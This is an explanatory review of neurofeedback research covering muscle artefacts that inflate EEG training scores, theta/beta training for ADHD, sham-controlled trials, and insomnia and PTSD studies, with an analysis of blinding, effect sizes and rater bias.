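This is weak evidence on which to base an instruction. The comparison depends on four people, who started about one standard deviation ahead of the other six, though the difference was not significant in so small a group. They may have been good at the task already and had no need to search for a method. The gamma group's results add no support, since hardly anyone's gamma changed and the one person without a strategy got worse.

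Another possible explanation is that someone who can't say how he moves the bar is doing it by tensing his forehead, as three of Paluch's students may have done. This seems unlikely in Kober's study, because muscle activity would probably have raised gamma too, and the sensorimotor group's gamma stayed level. Most trainers don't check gamma, and a trainee's own account can't replace that check.

### Guards and ways around them

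The most direct remedy is to record the muscles separately and withhold the reward when they are active. Salari and Rose (2013), in *A Brain-Computer-Interface for the Detection and Modulation of Gamma Band Activity*, placed electrodes on the neck and used two scalp electrodes near the temples to detect jaw clenching. If muscle activity rose by a larger percentage than the trained brain signal, a bar turned red and the score fell to zero. A similar bar monitored eye movements. Over three weekly training days, the number of contaminated segments fell by 17%. But the study had only eight volunteers and no group that trained without the bars, so practice alone may explain the drop. A trainee can still be rewarded for muscle tension by using a muscle that has no electrode, or by keeping the rise in muscle activity just below the rise in the trained signal.

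Many systems use a guard band instead, which needs no extra electrodes. The software monitors a faster range, such as 21 to 35 Hz in Kober's study, and stops the reward when activity there is too high. This can fail, as it did with Dessy's student. One likely reason is that muscle activity peaks at different frequencies in different people. Goncharova and colleagues found peaks anywhere from 16 to 38 Hz in the forehead and from 13 to 34 Hz in the jaw. When the peak falls inside the trained band, tension can raise the score more than it raises activity in the guard band. A guard band can also block rewards for real learning, because neighbouring brain rhythms tend to rise and fall together.

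An amplitude limit is even simpler but less effective. Many studies reject signals above 100 to 120 microvolts, yet Paluch's students could control the dots with muscle activity of about 70 microvolts or less. A lower limit, set separately for each machine, would catch more muscle activity, though a trainee can still learn to stay just below it.

Paluch and colleagues think that monitoring the 22–45 Hz band would be enough to keep muscle activity out of the feedback. Goncharova and colleagues argue that one or a few electrodes and frequency bands are not enough. The second view seems safer. Paluch and colleagues used the band to separate participants who used their muscles from those who didn't, with eight sessions of data. Live feedback requires recognizing slight tension within a second or two, which is much harder.

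Cleaning the data afterwards works better, but by then the trainee has already spent weeks practising the wrong skill. Pope and colleagues found that the best methods removed most muscle activity from the beta range, but none removed all of it across the scalp. They recommend recording from at least 64 electrodes. The Muse headband has far fewer, all on the forehead or around the ears, where muscle activity is strongest.

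Another option is to choose a goal that muscle tension works against, such as lowering beta. None of Paluch's six students who trained beta downwards became muscle users. In the double-blind trial *Neurofeedback-Linked Suppression of Cortical β Bursts Speeds Up Movement Initiation*, healthy people learned to lower beta within three training days and started movements faster, so downward training can affect behaviour, though it doesn't always. In *Self-regulation of the brain's right frontal Beta rhythm using a brain-computer interface*, 44 people learned to shift beta over six days, more easily down than up, but neither their resting beta nor their performance on later mental tasks changed. Downward training can also still reward a muscle change, because someone who arrives with a clenched jaw can lower the signal just by relaxing it.

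If the aim is relaxation, relaxing the muscles may be what the person needs. Paluch and colleagues cite experiments in which people who learned to relax their muscles raised their alpha activity at least as much as people who trained alpha directly. In one experiment, heart rate and breathing also showed that both groups had relaxed, and participants found the muscle training easier.

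## Theta/beta training for children with ADHD

The best-known neurofeedback treatment for ADHD also uses beta power. Software divides the power of a child's theta waves by the power of their beta waves, and rewards the child when this theta/beta ratio falls. Roley-Roberts, Pan and colleagues report in *For Which Children with ADHD is TBR Neurofeedback Effective?* (2022) that about one in ten American children with ADHD had tried some kind of neurofeedback by 2016. Researchers have tested theta/beta training in larger trials than alpha or beta training, and had parents and teachers rate the children's behaviour, which the treatment is meant to improve.

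### How the ratio became a target

*Pediatric Integrative Medicine Approaches to Attention Deficit Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)* traces the treatment to 1976, when Lubar and Shouse reported that a very overactive child had improved after training on a different signal, the sensorimotor rhythm. Lubar went on to develop protocols that discouraged theta and rewarded beta. The reasoning, as Janssen, Bink and colleagues (2016) summarize it in *Learning curves of theta/beta neurofeedback in children with ADHD*, is that theta tends to go with low alertness and beta with attention, and that children with ADHD may have too much theta and too little beta. In July 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the theta/beta ratio as a measure for diagnosing ADHD.

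As with alpha, a difference between groups of people became a training target. But the same paediatric review reports that about 26% of children with ADHD have an unusually high ratio, compared with 2.5% of healthy children. Roughly three in four children with the diagnosis therefore lack the abnormality that the training is supposed to correct. Even a high ratio does not reliably predict who will benefit, according to *Transdiagnostic EEG Signatures in ASD and ADHD*.

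The ratio also doesn't show whether theta or beta has changed. If theta power is 20 and beta power is 5, the ratio is 4. A child can lower it to 3 by reducing theta to 15, or by raising beta to about 6.7 while theta stays the same. Tensing the forehead muscles can contribute to that rise in measured beta.

### Another child's brain waves

*Double-Blind Placebo-Controlled Randomized Clinical Trial of Neurofeedback for Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder* (2020) reports the largest double-blind test, run by the Neurofeedback Collaborative Group under the Ohio State psychiatrist L. Eugene Arnold. The team recruited children aged 7 to 10 who had moderate or severe ADHD and a theta/beta ratio of at least 4.5. According to the theory, the training should help these children most. After two early dropouts, 84 children received real feedback and 58 received sham feedback.

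The control children's rewards depended on a recording of another child's session, with artefacts from their own signal added so that blinking hard or clenching the jaw to test the game still showed up. A researcher at another site programmed the treatment over the internet, so the trainers in the room did not need to know which treatment each child was getting.

The full course was 38 sessions. Roley-Roberts and colleagues explain that children stopped after 19 sessions if their ratings had not improved by at least 10%. Twenty-eight children stopped for this reason but stayed in the analysis. Another 104 finished the course, and ten stopped between sessions 19 and 38.

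*Neurofeedback for Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder* (Neurofeedback Collaborative Group, 2023) reports a follow-up of 120 of the 142 children 25 months after the start, about 21 months after treatment ended. The changes in inattention below are in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Real feedback | Sham feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent and teacher ratings, end of treatment | Improved by about 1.5 | Improved by about 1.5 | 0.01 (p = .965) |
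| Parent and teacher ratings, 13 months | Improved by about 1.5 | Improved by about 1.5 | 0.23 (p = .412) |
| Parent ratings, 25 months | Improved by 1.63 | Improved by 1.42 | Not significant |
| Much improved overall, end of treatment | 61% | 54% | p = .36 |
| Much improved overall, 25 months | 58.6% | 66% | Not significant |
| Needed medication, 25 months | 38.6% | 57.1% | p = .059 |

Blinding was unusually successful. The team did not reveal treatment assignments to children, parents or site staff until after the 25-month assessments, and only a quarter could correctly guess the control treatment.

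An improvement of 1.5 standard deviations is very large, but almost none of it depended on the child's own theta/beta ratio. With groups of this size, the margin of error is at least a third of a standard deviation either way, so the trial rules out a large specific effect but not a small one. The differences of about 0.2 at both follow-ups are consistent with either a small effect or none.

The trial had no untreated group, so it can't show how much each possible cause contributed to the rest of the improvement. The team admitted children only if both parents and teachers rated their inattention at least 1.5 standard deviations above the norm, which makes some regression to the mean likely. The researchers note that the gains resemble those in a well-known trial of medication and behaviour therapy, and suggest that the whole package works as a kind of psychotherapy. That may be right, but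 similar gains in a different trial with different children are weak evidence for it.

### The medication difference

Medication use was the only result that favoured real feedback. At 13 months, the children who had received real feedback needed significantly less medication than the control children (p = .012). At 25 months, 38.6% of them were taking medication, compared with 57.1% of the control children. If the control group's rate had also been 38.6%, about nine fewer of those children would have been taking it.

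Medical Xpress' *Benefits of neurofeedback for those with ADHD mainly due to unexpected factors* (2021) quotes Arnold as saying that the team had predicted this difference, so it was not a chance finding among dozens of measures. Arnold thought it might matter for children who can't tolerate the side effects of a full dose. *In-school neurofeedback training for ADHD* reports a similar result. Six months after training, the neurofeedback group was on the same dose of stimulants as before, while doses had risen by 9 mg in a group that did computer-based cognitive training and by 13 mg in the controls. However, Janssen and colleagues class that trial as unblinded, and parents who believe a treatment is working have less reason to ask for a higher dose.

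However, the difference in medication use had weakened by 25 months, and symptoms, assessed while the children were off medication, were about the same in both groups. The overall response rate was slightly higher in the control group. Chance could easily explain the difference in medication use, though families may have noticed something the rating scales missed. The difference deserves a separate trial with medication use as the main outcome.

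An average difference near zero can also hide gains in some children and losses in others. Roley-Roberts and colleagues split the sample by the children's other diagnoses. Those with an anxiety disorder but no oppositional defiant disorder (a pattern of angry and defiant behaviour) did worse on real feedback than on sham, by 0.79 standard deviations. By 13 months, those with oppositional defiant disorder but no anxiety had done better on real feedback, by 0.74 standard deviations. The researchers conclude that clinicians should not offer the training to anxious children with ADHD. The result is a good reason to look for harm in the next trial, but only eight of the anxious children had sham feedback, and the confidence interval runs from −1.55 to −0.04, so a couple of children could have produced it.

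### Why parents and teachers give different answers

Many earlier trials had reported that neurofeedback works. Westwood, Aggensteiner and colleagues (2025), in a meta-analysis also called *Neurofeedback for Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder*, pooled 38 randomized trials with 2,472 participants, most of them children. For every trial, they used ratings from the person closest to the treatment, such as a parent when the training took place at home. Where they could, they also used ratings from someone who probably did not know which treatment the child received, such as the teacher of a child treated in a clinic, or a parent in a sham trial.

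In the 20 trials with probably blinded ratings of total symptoms, neurofeedback reduced symptoms by 0.04 standard deviations more than the comparison did, with a confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.18. The gap between raters also appears in the same research network's two earlier meta-analyses.

| Meta-analysis | Rater closest to the treatment | Probably blinded rater |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
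| 2016 | 0.26 to 0.36 | 0.06 to 0.17 |
| 2025 | 0.19 to 0.26 | 0.03 to 0.04 |

Parents' hopes could explain the gap. A parent has driven a child to thirty sessions, perhaps paid for them, and then has to rate the child's inattention on a four-point scale. Because the accurate rating varies from week to week, a hopeful parent who picks the lower of two plausible answers on several questions will report what looks like an improvement in a child who has not changed. A teacher who has never heard of the treatment has no such reason to choose the lower rating.

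Parents usually report more benefit than teachers do, and this gap seems to come, at least in large part, from what parents know about the treatment. It could also arise because parents know their children better and see benefits at home that never reach the classroom, but blinded parents would see those benefits too. In the Collaborative Group's trial, according to Medical Xpress, blinded parents reported no more advantage for real feedback than teachers did.

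The blinded parents still reported large improvements, but they did so in both groups, because parents in both groups had the same grounds for hope. If an app asks its users whether they feel better but has no sham version, their answers, like those of unblinded parents, may reflect hope rather than an effect of the app.

Westwood and colleagues also compared neurofeedback with methylphenidate, the standard stimulant. In seven trials, the drug reduced total symptoms by 0.68 standard deviations more than neurofeedback did. People close to the treatment rated the symptoms, and they may have favoured either the drug or neurofeedback.

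### More credits, the same theta

Perhaps the children failed to benefit because they never learned to change the signal. Janssen and colleagues checked this session by session in 38 Dutch children, who completed about 29 sessions each. A child received a picture of a sun and credits for bringing a version of the theta/beta ratio below that day's baseline. As the child improved, the software required a larger drop and gave more credits.

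The theta/beta ratio fell mainly because beta rose. Theta did not fall within or across sessions, even though the steady rise in credits over the ten weeks looks like learning. On average, beta power was about 12% higher during the games than in the minute of baseline recording before them, while theta was only about 2% lower. By those averages, beta accounted for roughly five sixths of the fall in the ratio.

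The researchers could not rule out that muscle activity caused some of the increase in beta. They had told the children not to tense up and had corrected the signal for eye movements, but they did not record muscle activity separately. Beta rose only while the games were running, not during the baseline minutes. Tensing up in front of a screen would produce this pattern, but a brief burst of concentration might too.

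Over the sessions, theta fell significantly in 15 of the 38 children and rose significantly in seven. The falls may have had nothing to do with the training, because theta declines naturally as children grow, with a drop at around nine years old, and the children in the study were nearly ten on average. Neither theta changes nor beta changes were significantly related to changes in symptoms, as rated by parents or teachers.

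### The theta that helps

Even if a better version of the training did lower theta, it might not help, because theta at rest and theta during a task seem to reflect different things. *Theta/Beta Ratio Neurofeedback Effects on Resting and Task-Related Theta Activity* explains that high theta at rest goes with drowsiness, while brief rises in theta over the front and middle of the head during a task go with better self-control. One such rise occurs when people notice they have made a mistake. Children with ADHD may have too much theta at rest and too little during tasks.

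The training software measures only the amount of theta, so the helpful burst that occurs when a child notices a mistake in the game raises the ratio and counts against the reward. If the training succeeded, it might suppress both the helpful and the drowsy kinds of theta, and a child who lost both would score better than one who lost only the drowsy kind. Any system that optimizes a single number runs this risk when the number combines a process the person would be better without and one the person needs.

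The researchers looked for this harm in recordings the Collaborative Group had made before and after treatment, both while the children rested and while they did a task that involved picking out rare targets. Not all 142 children had usable data. Real training had no significant effect on resting theta. The results for theta after errors were inconclusive, both in children whose ADHD had gone into remission and in the others.

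This is not very reassuring. The children's theta did not go down, so the trial barely tested whether lowering it has side effects. Any such effects would first appear with a more capable system that found rewards or sounds that did shift theta.

### A target that follows the child

The fixed frequency bands may partly explain the poor learning. Brain rhythms differ between children and within the same child from day to day, so a band that suits one session may be wrong for another. Wang, Hui and colleagues (2026) tested a target that adjusts to each child in *A double‐blind randomized controlled trial of personalized upper‐alpha neurofeedback*. They also suggest that the theta/beta ratio was a poor choice of target because it largely reflects the overall slope of the EEG spectrum, a fairly stable trait that may be hard to change in a few weeks.

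In their Hong Kong trial, they analysed data from 48 children aged 6 to 12, of whom 26 received real feedback and 22 received sham feedback. Before each of eight sessions, software found the child's peak alpha frequency. The child then had to raise power in the two hertz above that peak and lower it in a band below. For a child with a peak at 9 Hz, that meant more activity from 9 to 11 Hz and less from 3 to 8 Hz. The lower band includes all of theta, so the worry about helpful theta applies here too. The child watched an aeroplane that flew forwards as the ratio of the upper band to the lower one rose. In the sham version, another child's recording moved the aeroplane.

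The training changed the children's brain waves. The ratio rose by 26% during a typical run with real feedback and by 6% with sham feedback. Wang and colleagues counted a child as a learner if the ratio was higher in the last session than in the first. Of the 26 children who received real feedback, 21 met this standard, compared with eight of the 22 in the sham group. The standard is loose, since about half of all children would meet it through random drift, but the gap between the groups is wide.

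The children's symptoms improved about equally in both groups. On a scale from −3 to +3, parents' ratings fell by 0.44 points with real feedback and 0.42 with sham. Six months later, there was still no significant difference among the 34 children whose parents responded. Correct guesses about which treatment a child received do not explain the result, since 27 of 48 caregivers and 29 of 48 staff guessed correctly, which is close to chance.

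Real feedback improved brain-wave scores without providing extra relief. This fits the pattern of proxy gaming, but the trial is too small to be conclusive. Its confidence interval ranges from real feedback being 0.86 standard deviations better to 0.74 worse. Wang and colleagues argue that low power alone is unlikely to explain the null result because the observed difference was so small, but a small trial can find a small difference even when the true one is fairly large. The trial also had no group on standard theta/beta training, so it can't show how much of the learning was due to personalization.

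Children who had real feedback reacted faster on a computer test than children who had sham, and their speed at putting pegs into holes with their weaker hand improved more. They did not make fewer impulsive errors or get better at telling targets from distractors. The two gains were among nine measures, none of them the main outcome, but Westwood and colleagues also found a small gain in processing speed across trials (0.35 standard deviations, barely significant). The training may well have a specific effect on speed. However, parents had brought their children for help with attention and behaviour, and on those the sham did as well as real feedback.

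### Is sham feedback a fair test?

Supporters of neurofeedback have long argued that sham-controlled trials are unfair to it. Pigott, Cannon and Trullinger made this argument in *The Fallacy of Sham-Controlled Neurofeedback Trials* (2018), a reply to Thibault and colleagues. They examined six sham-controlled trials that had checked whether children learned to control the trained signal, and found no evidence of such learning in any of them. They blamed training methods that, in their view, broke the basic rules of learning by reward.

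Suppose, for example, that the software automatically adjusts the reward threshold so that every child succeeds about 80% of the time. This is convenient because trainers don't have to adjust it themselves, so they don't need to know which children are receiving sham training. The rewards still mark a child's better moments within any half-minute. But a child whose theta is falling week by week earns no more than one whose theta is rising, so neither can tell from the rewards whether they are making progress.

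This complaint is reasonable, and researchers have tried to address it. One Dutch team switched from automatic to manual thresholds after a pilot study, although this meant the therapists knew which children had real feedback. Janssen and colleagues list the resulting trial among those in which children improved about as much with sham feedback. The Hong Kong trial is a stronger test because most of its children did learn, and their parents still saw no extra benefit. When Westwood and colleagues restricted their analysis to trials that had demonstrated learning, the result hardly changed, though only five trials qualified.

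The complaint also weakens the case for the treatment it defends. If children in six trials got better without learning anything, the improvement that clinics see may not have required learning either. Thibault, Veissière and colleagues (2018) replied in *EEG-Neurofeedback and the Correction of Misleading Information*, and Neff (2024) defended the trials' methods in *Sham-Controlled Neurofeedback Trials in ADHD are Appropriately Using Operant Conditioning*. Arnold and Debeus (2024) have put the Collaborative Group's EEG files in a public archive, under the title *Double-Blind 2-Site Randomized Clinical Trial of Neurofeedback for ADHD*, so critics can now check whether the children learned more or less than the team reported.

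#### Sham as a treatment

Another objection is that the sham groups improved because sham is itself a treatment. Schummer and Sguigna (2024) argue that the control children in the Collaborative Group's trial were getting live feedback on their muscle tension, which may itself reduce ADHD symptoms. Both groups also received advice on sleep and breakfast. Wang and colleagues make a milder version of this point about their own sham, in which the children sat still for most of an hour, kept their attention on a screen, and received a lot of praise for trying.

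Extras such as the praise and the breakfast advice could plausibly explain why children on sham feedback improved. They don't explain why children on real feedback improved no more, since those children received the same extras plus the brain training. The training could still be effective if the extras alone had already produced all the improvement possible. The painkiller experiment showed that effects can overlap in this way, but a family could then get the same benefit from the cheaper extras.

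In the probably blinded ratings, Westwood and colleagues did not find that neurofeedback looked better against waiting lists and usual care than against active shams, although few trials had the least active controls. Neurofeedback should look better in those comparisons if active shams were hiding a benefit.

Some researchers have replaced sham feedback with a real skill for the control group to learn. *Neurofeedback in children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD)* (Holtmann, Pniewski and colleagues, 2014) set out the plan for a German trial in which 144 children would learn to control either slow shifts in their EEG or the muscles at the top of their shoulders. Nobody had to deceive a child, and both groups could succeed. But the children in the muscle group were told to use their shoulders, the trainers knew which group each child was in, and any parent could find out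 by asking. When the results appeared in 2017, parents reported more improvement with brain feedback than with muscle feedback but teachers did not, so the trial again showed the disagreement between raters that sham feedback is designed to prevent.

#### Children who suspect a sham

Doubt might also spoil the training, because a child who has heard that the game may be fake has less reason to try, even if it is real. In *Yes, I can* (2020), Gevensleben, Schmiedeke and colleagues tested this on 22 children with ADHD. All had two sessions of real theta/beta feedback, but the researchers told ten of them that the bars on the screen might be moving at random. Only the 12 who were not told this managed to raise their beta.

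The study is very small, and the overall difference between the groups was not significant (p = .08). The researchers assigned children by their place on a waiting list, and two sessions are far fewer than 38. Still, the effect is believable, and it would make sham trials underestimate what neurofeedback does in a clinic where nobody doubts that the feedback is real. How much it matters depends on how many children suspect they are getting a sham. In the Collaborative Group's trial, only a quarter of guesses about the control treatment were right, so suspicion can't have been widespread among the children on sham. In Hong Kong, four out of five children on real feedback learned even though their families had agreed to a trial with a sham group.

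#### The standard protocols

The strongest result for neurofeedback's defenders comes from Westwood and colleagues' own analysis. In nine trials of well-established protocols, with 681 participants in total, neurofeedback beat the comparison by 0.21 standard deviations on probably blinded ratings (confidence interval 0.02 to 0.40). An effect of that size would put the average treated child ahead of about 58% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

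Westwood and colleagues doubt that parents or doctors would notice such a small difference. It was also one of many subgroup results, and it disappeared when they analyzed inattention and hyperactivity separately. The nine trials used protocols that train quite different signals. Theta/beta training is one of the standard protocols, and in its largest blinded trial the difference at the end of treatment was 0.01.

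A true effect of 0.2 standard deviations would still fit almost all of these results, including the follow-up differences in the Collaborative Group's trial. None of the trials was large enough to confirm or rule out an effect of that size, which would take about 360 children per group. For a family choosing a treatment now, the likely benefit of the training itself, after dozens of sessions, is between zero and 0.2 standard deviations. Methylphenidate did considerably better in direct comparisons.

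## Insomnia and trauma: three sham-controlled trials with different results

The ADHD trials relied mainly on ratings from parents and teachers, but insomnia trials can also measure sleep itself with polysomnography, an overnight laboratory recording of brain and muscle activity, eye movements and breathing. Researchers can then compare how well people slept with how well they think they slept.

Two insomnia trials and one trauma trial used quite different treatments and shams. One insomnia trial found no advantage for real feedback (Schabus, Griessenberger and colleagues, 2017, *Better than sham?*). The other found a small advantage (Tegeler, Shaltout and colleagues, 2020, *High‐resolution, relational, resonance‐based, electroencephalic mirroring (HIRREM) improves symptoms and autonomic function*). The trauma trial is harder to classify (Nicholson, Densmore and colleagues, 2023, *Homeostatic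 normalization of alpha brain rhythms within the default-mode network*).

| | Schabus and colleagues | Tegeler and colleagues | Nicholson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 25 with insomnia, who each had both treatments | 107 with insomnia | 38 with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) |
| Real treatment | Reward for raising 12–15 Hz activity | Own brain activity played back as tones | Reward for lowering alpha |
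| Sham | Reward for raising other frequencies | Random tones | Replay of a successful trainee's session |
| Brain signal | Rose, but only during sessions | Not reported | Somewhat lower than with sham during sessions |
| Objective outcomes | No change in sleep | Heart measures improved; no sleep recordings | None for symptoms |
| Symptoms | Improved equally in both | Improved in both, slightly more with real | Improved in both; difference not significant |

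### Patients who felt better but slept the same

During light sleep, the brain produces sleep spindles, which are short bursts of activity at about 12 to 15 Hz. The sensorimotor rhythm, which is strongest when people are awake and still, has the same frequency. Therapists hoped training this rhythm by day would strengthen spindles at night and so improve sleep. The same Salzburg laboratory had already reported promising results in *Enhancing sleep quality and memory in insomnia using instrumental sensorimotor rhythm conditioning*, but called them preliminary.

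For the new trial, each patient had 12 sessions of real training and 12 of sham, with three months between the two courses. Each also spent nine nights in the sleep laboratory. A needle on a screen turned further as the rewarded rhythm grew stronger. In sham sessions, the needle followed a different frequency band between 7 and 20 Hz, which changed from session to session. Patients could therefore succeed at the task, but no single frequency was rewarded throughout.

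Patients learned to raise their 12–15 Hz activity in the real sessions but not in the sham sessions. But their brain activity at rest and during sleep did not change, nor did their sleep spindles, and the recordings showed no improvement in sleep. Their sleep complaints eased about equally after the real and sham courses.

As in the Hong Kong ADHD trial, real feedback improved the score without giving extra relief. In this trial, the recordings also show that the skill did not carry over from training to sleep, so the trial couldn't test whether stronger spindles would improve sleep. By a rough calculation, 25 patients who each try both treatments are enough to detect a specific effect of about 0.6 standard deviations, but would usually miss one of 0.2 or 0.3.

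Schabus and colleagues attribute the relief to trust, care and empathy from the experimenters. That is plausible, although the trial had no untreated group to rule out recovery over time. But untreated insomnia patients barely improved in the trials that Krogsbøll and colleagues reviewed, so time alone is a less likely explanation.

Other studies of this rhythm give little reason to expect more. In *No effects of successful bidirectional SMR feedback training*, 26 healthy volunteers learned to raise and lower both their sensorimotor rhythm and their heart rate variability. Their spindles during naps, movements at night and self-rated sleep did not change. But healthy sleepers have little room to improve, and the effects of training in both directions may cancel out. In *Differential effects of theta/beta and SMR neurofeedback in ADHD*, 74% of the patients who trained the rhythm learned to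 raise it, but they did no better clinically than the others, and their sleep ratings improved less.

The most encouraging recent result is weak. In *Effects of Olfactory Learning Context Reactivation During Sleep on Training Success*, Lechinger, Newe and colleagues (2025) gave 49 healthy adults eight sessions of either sensorimotor training or random-frequency feedback. The sensorimotor group tended to sleep a little more efficiently afterwards (p = .07), but their sensorimotor rhythm had not risen, so any benefit to sleep probably came from relaxation.

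### Is a strong placebo good enough?

In *Neurofeedback or Neuroplacebo?*, a commentary on the Salzburg trial, Thibault, Lifshitz and Raz (2017) call neurofeedback a possible "superplacebo", a placebo that both the practitioner and the patient take for a proven treatment. Expensive placebo pills relieve more than cheap ones, and placebo injections more than pills, so a treatment as elaborate as neurofeedback might relieve more still. They suggest that some patients may gain more from a superplacebo than from other available treatments.

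Schabus and colleagues also warn that poor sleep can damage health, and that a patient who feels better but sleeps as badly as before may stop looking for treatment. They conclude that neurofeedback can't be recommended in place of cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia, the standard alternative. Recio-Rodriguez, Fernandez-Crespo and colleagues (2024), in *Neurofeedback to enhance sleep quality and insomnia*, pooled five trials of self-rated sleep quality and found that the control groups improved slightly more than the neurofeedback groups, by 0.57 points on a 21-point scale. In three trials of insomnia severity, neither did better. The controls ranged from sham feedback to cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness, so these averages compare neurofeedback with a mixture of alternatives and don't isolate its specific effect.

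A typical clinic course of neurofeedback takes 20 to 30 sessions and costs $2,000 to $3,000, according to *Neurofeedback Training For Insomnia No Better Than Sham* (Neurocritic, 2017). But in the Salzburg trial, patients' control of the signal seemed to level off after only a few sessions, according to Thibault and colleagues.

### Objections to the Salzburg trial

In *Neurofeedback and the Neural Representation of Self*, Ioannides (2018) objects that the sham was a kind of neurofeedback, because patients who received it also learned to raise activity at 15 to 20 Hz. If so, the trial compared two active treatments, and similar results don't show that neither works.

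This is a fair criticism of the sham, but it does not support the theory. If training at 15 to 20 Hz relieves insomnia just as well as training at 12 to 15 Hz, then the rhythm's match with sleep spindles, the reason for choosing it, is irrelevant. Measured sleep did not improve after either course. Paluch's students also found that tensing the forehead easily raises activity at 15 to 20 Hz, so learning in that range may not have involved the brain much. A replayed recording would have been a better sham.

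Ioannides also argues that trials hold the training fixed, while a good practitioner changes it when a client gets bored or stops improving. This may matter, but the benefit would have to be shown in a different trial, where a practitioner could adjust the sessions in both groups without knowing which patients have real feedback.

Nine of the 25 patients were "misperceivers", who complained of insomnia but slept normally in the laboratory. Training could hardly improve their already normal recordings, so including them made an objective benefit harder to detect. Schabus and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they analysed the two kinds of patient separately, but with groups of 16 and nine they could detect only large differences.

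People who misperceive their sleep also make it harder to define the target outcome. Feeling better may be all that treatment can achieve for someone who sleeps normally but lies awake worrying about it, but it is only part of what treatment can achieve for someone who really sleeps five hours a night. A system that optimizes reported sleep would treat these two users alike, while one that optimizes recorded sleep would detect no problem in the first.

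### Tones that need no learning

In HIRREM, the treatment that Tegeler and colleagues tested, sensors pick up brain activity, software identifies particular frequencies, and earbuds play them back as tones in as little as 4 to 8 milliseconds. Meanwhile, the user relaxes, reads or does a word search, without trying to raise a score. The researchers suppose that the brain resonates with the tones and settles into a better balance.

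If HIRREM works, it avoids one weakness of neurofeedback, which is that many people never learn to control the signal. It also resembles AI systems that choose sounds for a passive user, although its software does not learn which tones help.

All 107 participants scored at least 15 on the Insomnia Severity Index, a seven-question scale from 0 to 28. The researchers assigned 56 to tones linked to their brain activity and 51 to random tones and sensors that recorded nothing. Each participant was scheduled for ten sessions of 90 minutes to two hours. Eight to ten weeks after the last session, scores had fallen by 6.98 points with linked tones and 4.93 with random tones.

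The difference of 2.05 points was just significant (p = .045), which implies a confidence interval from almost zero to about four points. By 16 to 18 weeks, the advantage was still about two points but no longer significant (p = .058). The group that heard random tones improved about 70% as much as the treatment group. Some of that improvement may have come from avoiding caffeine after 1 p.m. and giving up alcohol during the sessions and for three weeks afterwards, as the researchers asked everyone to do.

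Tegeler and colleagues call the improvement clinically meaningful with tones linked to the brain but not with random tones. They are comparing each group's total improvement with a threshold that falls between the two. The link itself seems to have added two points, which is well below any such threshold.

#### Who guessed right

Participants and most staff did not know who received which tones, but the technologists who ran the sessions did. At the start, about two thirds of each group expected to get the real treatment. After four sessions, the two groups' guesses were still similar. By the main assessment, 47% of the linked-tone group thought they had received the real treatment, compared with 22% of the random-tone group (p = .01).

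People may have guessed which treatment they got from how well they were sleeping. Or they may have noticed something about the tones or the technologists, and then rated their sleep accordingly. The trial can't separate these explanations, but the second probably can't account for the whole two-point difference between the groups. The share of people who believed they had the real treatment differed by about 25 percentage points, so believing would have to improve a person's score by about eight points to produce that difference alone. That seems too much, since it is more than the whole improvement in either group. But if believing improved scores by only two points, it would account for half a point of the difference, and the remaining 1.5 points would no longer be significant.

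#### Heart measures and sleep diaries

The stronger evidence comes from ten-minute recordings of heart rate and blood pressure. Heart rate variability and baroreflex sensitivity (how strongly heart rate responds to changes in blood pressure) both rose in the linked-tone group. Both differed significantly from the random-tone group at all three follow-ups. Tegeler and colleagues argue that a placebo is more likely to change what people report than how their hearts function.

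This is a reasonable argument, and gaming is an unlikely explanation because nothing in the sessions rewarded heart rate variability. But the heart measures are proxies. Slower breathing raises some of them, and people who believed they were in the placebo group may have been less relaxed. At the main assessment, one measure of variability had also worsened in the random-tone group, which widened the gap. The heart recordings also don't measure whether anyone slept longer.

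The trial relied on sleep diaries, in which people who had linked tones reported falling asleep faster and sleeping longer than those who had random tones. Before treatment, insomnia scores correlated at about −0.5 with how rested people felt on waking and how they rated their sleep, but were not related to the other diary entries, including how long they had slept. The insomnia score, which was the main outcome, therefore seems to measure how people feel about their sleep much more than how much they get. A tracker's sleep score might change those feelings without changing the sleep itself.

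Tegeler and colleagues did not use polysomnography or a wrist motion sensor, and they suggest both for future studies. Staff recorded participants' brain activity at the start and at the main assessment, but the paper reports only symptoms and cardiovascular measures. It therefore offers no evidence that the tones changed the brain, which is the first step in the proposed mechanism.

One author, Lee Gerdes, worked for Brain State Technologies, which owns the HIRREM trademark, and another, Sung Lee, had worked there before. Both helped design the trial and interpret its results, and Sung Lee also helped analyse the data. The company's employees also co-wrote an earlier pilot, *Open label, randomized, crossover pilot trial of high-resolution, relational, resonance-based, electroencephalic mirroring* (Tegeler, Kumar and colleagues, 2012), in which the 20 participants knew whether they were being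 treated or waiting. By contrast, a public grant from the Austrian science fund FWF supported the Salzburg work, and the grant's description set out the random-frequency sham in advance. The HIRREM result could still be correct, but it needs independent replication because its p-value was .045 and the team had a stake in the product.

### Lowering alpha to treat trauma

Like the 1970s trainers, who believed that more alpha meant more calm, Nicholson and colleagues wanted their patients to end up with more alpha, but they trained them to produce less. Before training, the patients with PTSD had less alpha than healthy people, mainly towards the front of the brain. Earlier experiments suggested that pushing alpha down for a while makes it rebound, perhaps because the brain corrects for the disturbance.

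Patients came once a week for 20 weeks. After an introductory visit, they spent 20 minutes per session trying to lower their alpha activity, which revealed a hidden photo or moved a cartoon character. The 18 control patients saw a replay from a successful trainee in the other group, with artefacts from their own recordings added, as in the largest ADHD trial. Neither the patients nor the assistant running the sessions knew who was getting the replay. Assessors used a standard clinical interview to score PTSD severity.

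| Average PTSD severity | Real feedback (20 patients) | Sham feedback (18 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.5 | 39.9 |
| After training | 23.2 | 32.8 |
| Three months later | 23.7 | 31.8 |

#### Changes within each group

Both groups probably improved. Severity fell by 13.3 points with real feedback and by 7.2 with sham. The paper's abstract emphasizes that only the first drop was significant, but the researchers had set a strict threshold of p < .008 because they were making six comparisons. The sham group's improvements, with p-values of roughly .03 after training and .02 three months later, would have passed the usual threshold of .05.

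#### Differences between the groups

A significant change in only one group does not show that the groups differ. A direct comparison of the two groups' changes found no significant difference, and their scores did not differ significantly after training or three months later.

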